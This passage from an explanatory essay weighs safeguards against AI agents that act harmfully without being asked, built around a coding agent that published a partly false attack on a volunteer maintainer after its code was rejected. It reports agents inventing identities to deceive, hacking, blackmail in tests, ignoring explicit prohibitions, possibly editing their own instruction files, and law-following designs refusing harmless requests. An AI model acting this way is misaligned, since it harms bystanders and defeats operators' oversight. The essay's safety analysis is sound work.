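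Conversations about ethical dilemmas may have the same weakness, because the user has already identified the dilemma. A more relevant test would give an agent routine tasks on copies of real websites, include some forms that would have serious consequences on the live sites, and count how often the agent stopped before submitting those forms.

The tip is weak evidence against teaching models the reasons for good conduct, because Anthropic says it began applying these methods to its released models with Claude Opus 4.5, which came after Haiku 4.5. The behaviour of later models is more worrying. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a maintainer, although the testers had switched off its hacking filters. When Anthropic recreated one of Mythos 5's earlier hacking incidents as a simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at "concerning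 rates". They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to the real world.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. Better training can reduce attacks and false statements, but an operator still needs safeguards against those that remain.

### Law-following AI

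In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing agents to obey a broad range of laws, even when their operators want otherwise. An agent would have legal duties without becoming a legal person. Before acting, it would consider whether a planned step was lawful, perhaps using a legal research tool, and refuse if it was not.

The law already covers far more situations than an operator could list, and legislatures and courts keep it up to date. It also gives an agent duties to people, such as Shambaugh, who never agreed to deal with it. But many of the relevant laws depend on the actor's state of mind. An agent checking its plan against an offence of knowingly giving false information would have to decide whether it "knows" anything.

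Developers could avoid that difficulty by teaching agents to follow the part of an offence that describes the act and ignore the part about intent. An agent would then never report a sighting to the police without a basis for it, whatever its state of mind. This is stricter than the law is with people, but an agent has no liberty to lose. Agents would also refuse some harmless requests, such as a novelist's request for help with a fictional police report.

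No published experiment shows that training agents to follow the law would prevent unrequested attacks, and the closest evidence is discouraging. In Lee and colleagues' office tasks, agents that broke a rule under pressure usually had that rule in their input. An agent can also do a lot of harm legally. Much of the post about Shambaugh was probably opinion, so a law-abiding agent could have removed the invented details and published the rest.

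### Penalties for side effects

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is in its path and nobody told it to care about vases. One remedy is to lower the robot's score in training whenever it changes its surroundings more than necessary:

score = task reward − λ × (difference between the world after the action and the world if the agent had done nothing)

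The number λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for a change. The penalty applies whether the harm was a means to the goal or a by-product, so nobody has to determine what the agent was aiming for first.

In the invented case of the coding agent, publishing a hostile post was worth 0.9 to the agent and silence was worth 0.5, so a penalty above 0.4 would make it stay silent. Suppose the agent could also make a polite appeal, which takes 0.1 in effort and raises the chance of acceptance to 8%. The appeal is worth 0.08 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.7, so a penalty just above 0.2 is enough to make the appeal the best choice. Because a decent alternative lowers the penalty needed, operators have a good reason to tell an agent what to do after a rejection as well as what to avoid.

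Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested a related penalty in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agents played SafeLife, a game in which careless moves can wreck patterns of living cells. The agents lost points for changing their ability to achieve an unrelated, randomly generated goal. They completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead.

The damage done by words is much harder to measure. A blog post barely changes the computer that stores it, and the harm occurs when people read it and think less of somebody. A broad measure of change would also penalise an agent for getting code accepted, since that alters software many people use, and an agent that did nothing would score well.

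Developers could use another AI model to estimate the harm to people and base the penalty on that estimate. But the agent would then learn to overlook the harms that model misses. Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good training examples using the model Anthropic used to score responses, and the results were even worse than with their first method. They think the scoring model was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such situations.

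### Limits in the personality file

Most operators can't retrain a model, but they can write clearer instructions. "Don't be an asshole" requires the agent to recognise its own behaviour as obnoxious, which is difficult if it has presented the attack as a fight against discrimination. A better instruction would be "Never publish anything about a named person. If a maintainer rejects your code, thank them and move on to another task."

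There is reasonable evidence that explicit limits help, though models don't always obey them. In Lee and colleagues' tests, agents broke rules far less often when the user had stated them than when they appeared only in a document. After the hacking incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic suggested that a prompt clearly identifying the forbidden systems might have prevented them all, according to The Decoder, but this was too optimistic. In Anthropic's later replays, an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder given a few turns earlier. Models in the 2025 blackmail study also frequently disobeyed explicit instructions, as The Jerusalem Post notes.

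The position of the limit may therefore matter. The model receives the personality file with every call, but hours of later work may separate the file from the decision to publish. Operators would be wise to repeat the limit in the publishing tool's description, where the model will encounter it when considering whether to post. They should also stop the agent from editing the file, since it might otherwise delete or change even a well-written limit.

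A ban on naming people restricts a coding agent very little. For example, the agent couldn't publicly thank a maintainer by name for useful advice. An operator could make an exception for praise, but the agent would then have to judge what counts as praise, and it might mistake sarcasm for it.

### Approval before publication

Human approval is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The agent has no permission to publish by itself, and the agent software keeps each draft private until a person releases it.

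Reading everything an agent writes would defeat the purpose of having one. Suppose an agent writes 40 posts a day, four of which name someone, and a person needs five minutes to read each post. Reviewing all 40 would take more than three hours, but reviewing only those four would take 20 minutes. A filter could identify the four, although it would need to recognise usernames and phrases such as "the maintainer who rejected my code".

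The approver doesn't have to verify every detail. MJ Rathbun's operator might not have known which claims about Shambaugh were false, but anyone who read the post would have seen that a bug-fixing agent was attacking a volunteer.

**People get tired of approving things.** MJ Rathbun's operator was already telling the agent not to ask about comments. If the agent had asked them to approve every reply, they might have clicked "yes" without reading, or turned the system off. Asking only about posts that name someone would make this less likely, because the requests would be rarer and more obviously important.

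**The agent may have another way to publish.** Requiring approval for blog posts would not stop the agent from making an accusation in a code comment or an email. In the AISI tests, the agent harmed people by writing to them as well as by posting in public, so the approval requirement would have had to cover direct messages too.

Someone who reads a libel and approves its release faces much greater legal risk than someone who never looked. Unless the law also penalizes failing to check, some operators may prefer not to know what their agents produce.

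Approval is also impractical for some automated work. When an agent filled in forms on random web pages in a large test, no one at Anthropic could have read every form, so submitting them to copies of those pages would have been a better safeguard.

### What would have stopped the attack on Shambaugh

The table assumes that the operator neither ordered the attack nor saw it in advance. It assesses each measure by itself.

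| Measure | Would it have stopped the post? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A longer list of banned acts | Only if the list happened to include personal attacks | The author would have had to think of them |
| A developer's written standard | Unlikely | The model would have had to follow it despite a combative personality file |
| Training in the reasons for good conduct | Possibly | The operator switched between several companies' models, which may have had different training |
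| Law-following training | In part | The agent could have published the opinions without the false details |
| A penalty for side effects | Possibly, in theory | Nobody has a reliable measure of damage to a reputation |
| A clear ban on posts about named people, in a file the agent can't edit | Probably | Agents sometimes disobey clear instructions |
| Approval before publishing anything about a named person | Almost certainly | The operator might have approved it without reading |

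How far training would have helped depends partly on why the agent wrote the post. Anthropic describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing the decision. If so, it resembles the blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and training against the use of harmful means could have made it less likely. If the agent was only looking for something to put on its blog, it may not have recognised any temptation it needed to resist, and that training would probably have helped less.

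The two most promising measures work only if the operator doesn't want the attack. An operator who wanted it would have removed the ban or clicked "approve", so Shambaugh's only protection would have been a model that refused to write the post.

Careless operators are easier to deal with if they don't have to set up the safeguards themselves. Agent software could require approval by default for posts about named people and prevent the agent from changing that setting. A hobbyist who didn't want to read the posts would have to turn the protection off deliberately. MJ Rathbun's operator had little reason to do that. They had asked for a blog to keep up with the agent's work, and reading the post about Shambaugh before it went online would have taken no longer than reading it afterwards.
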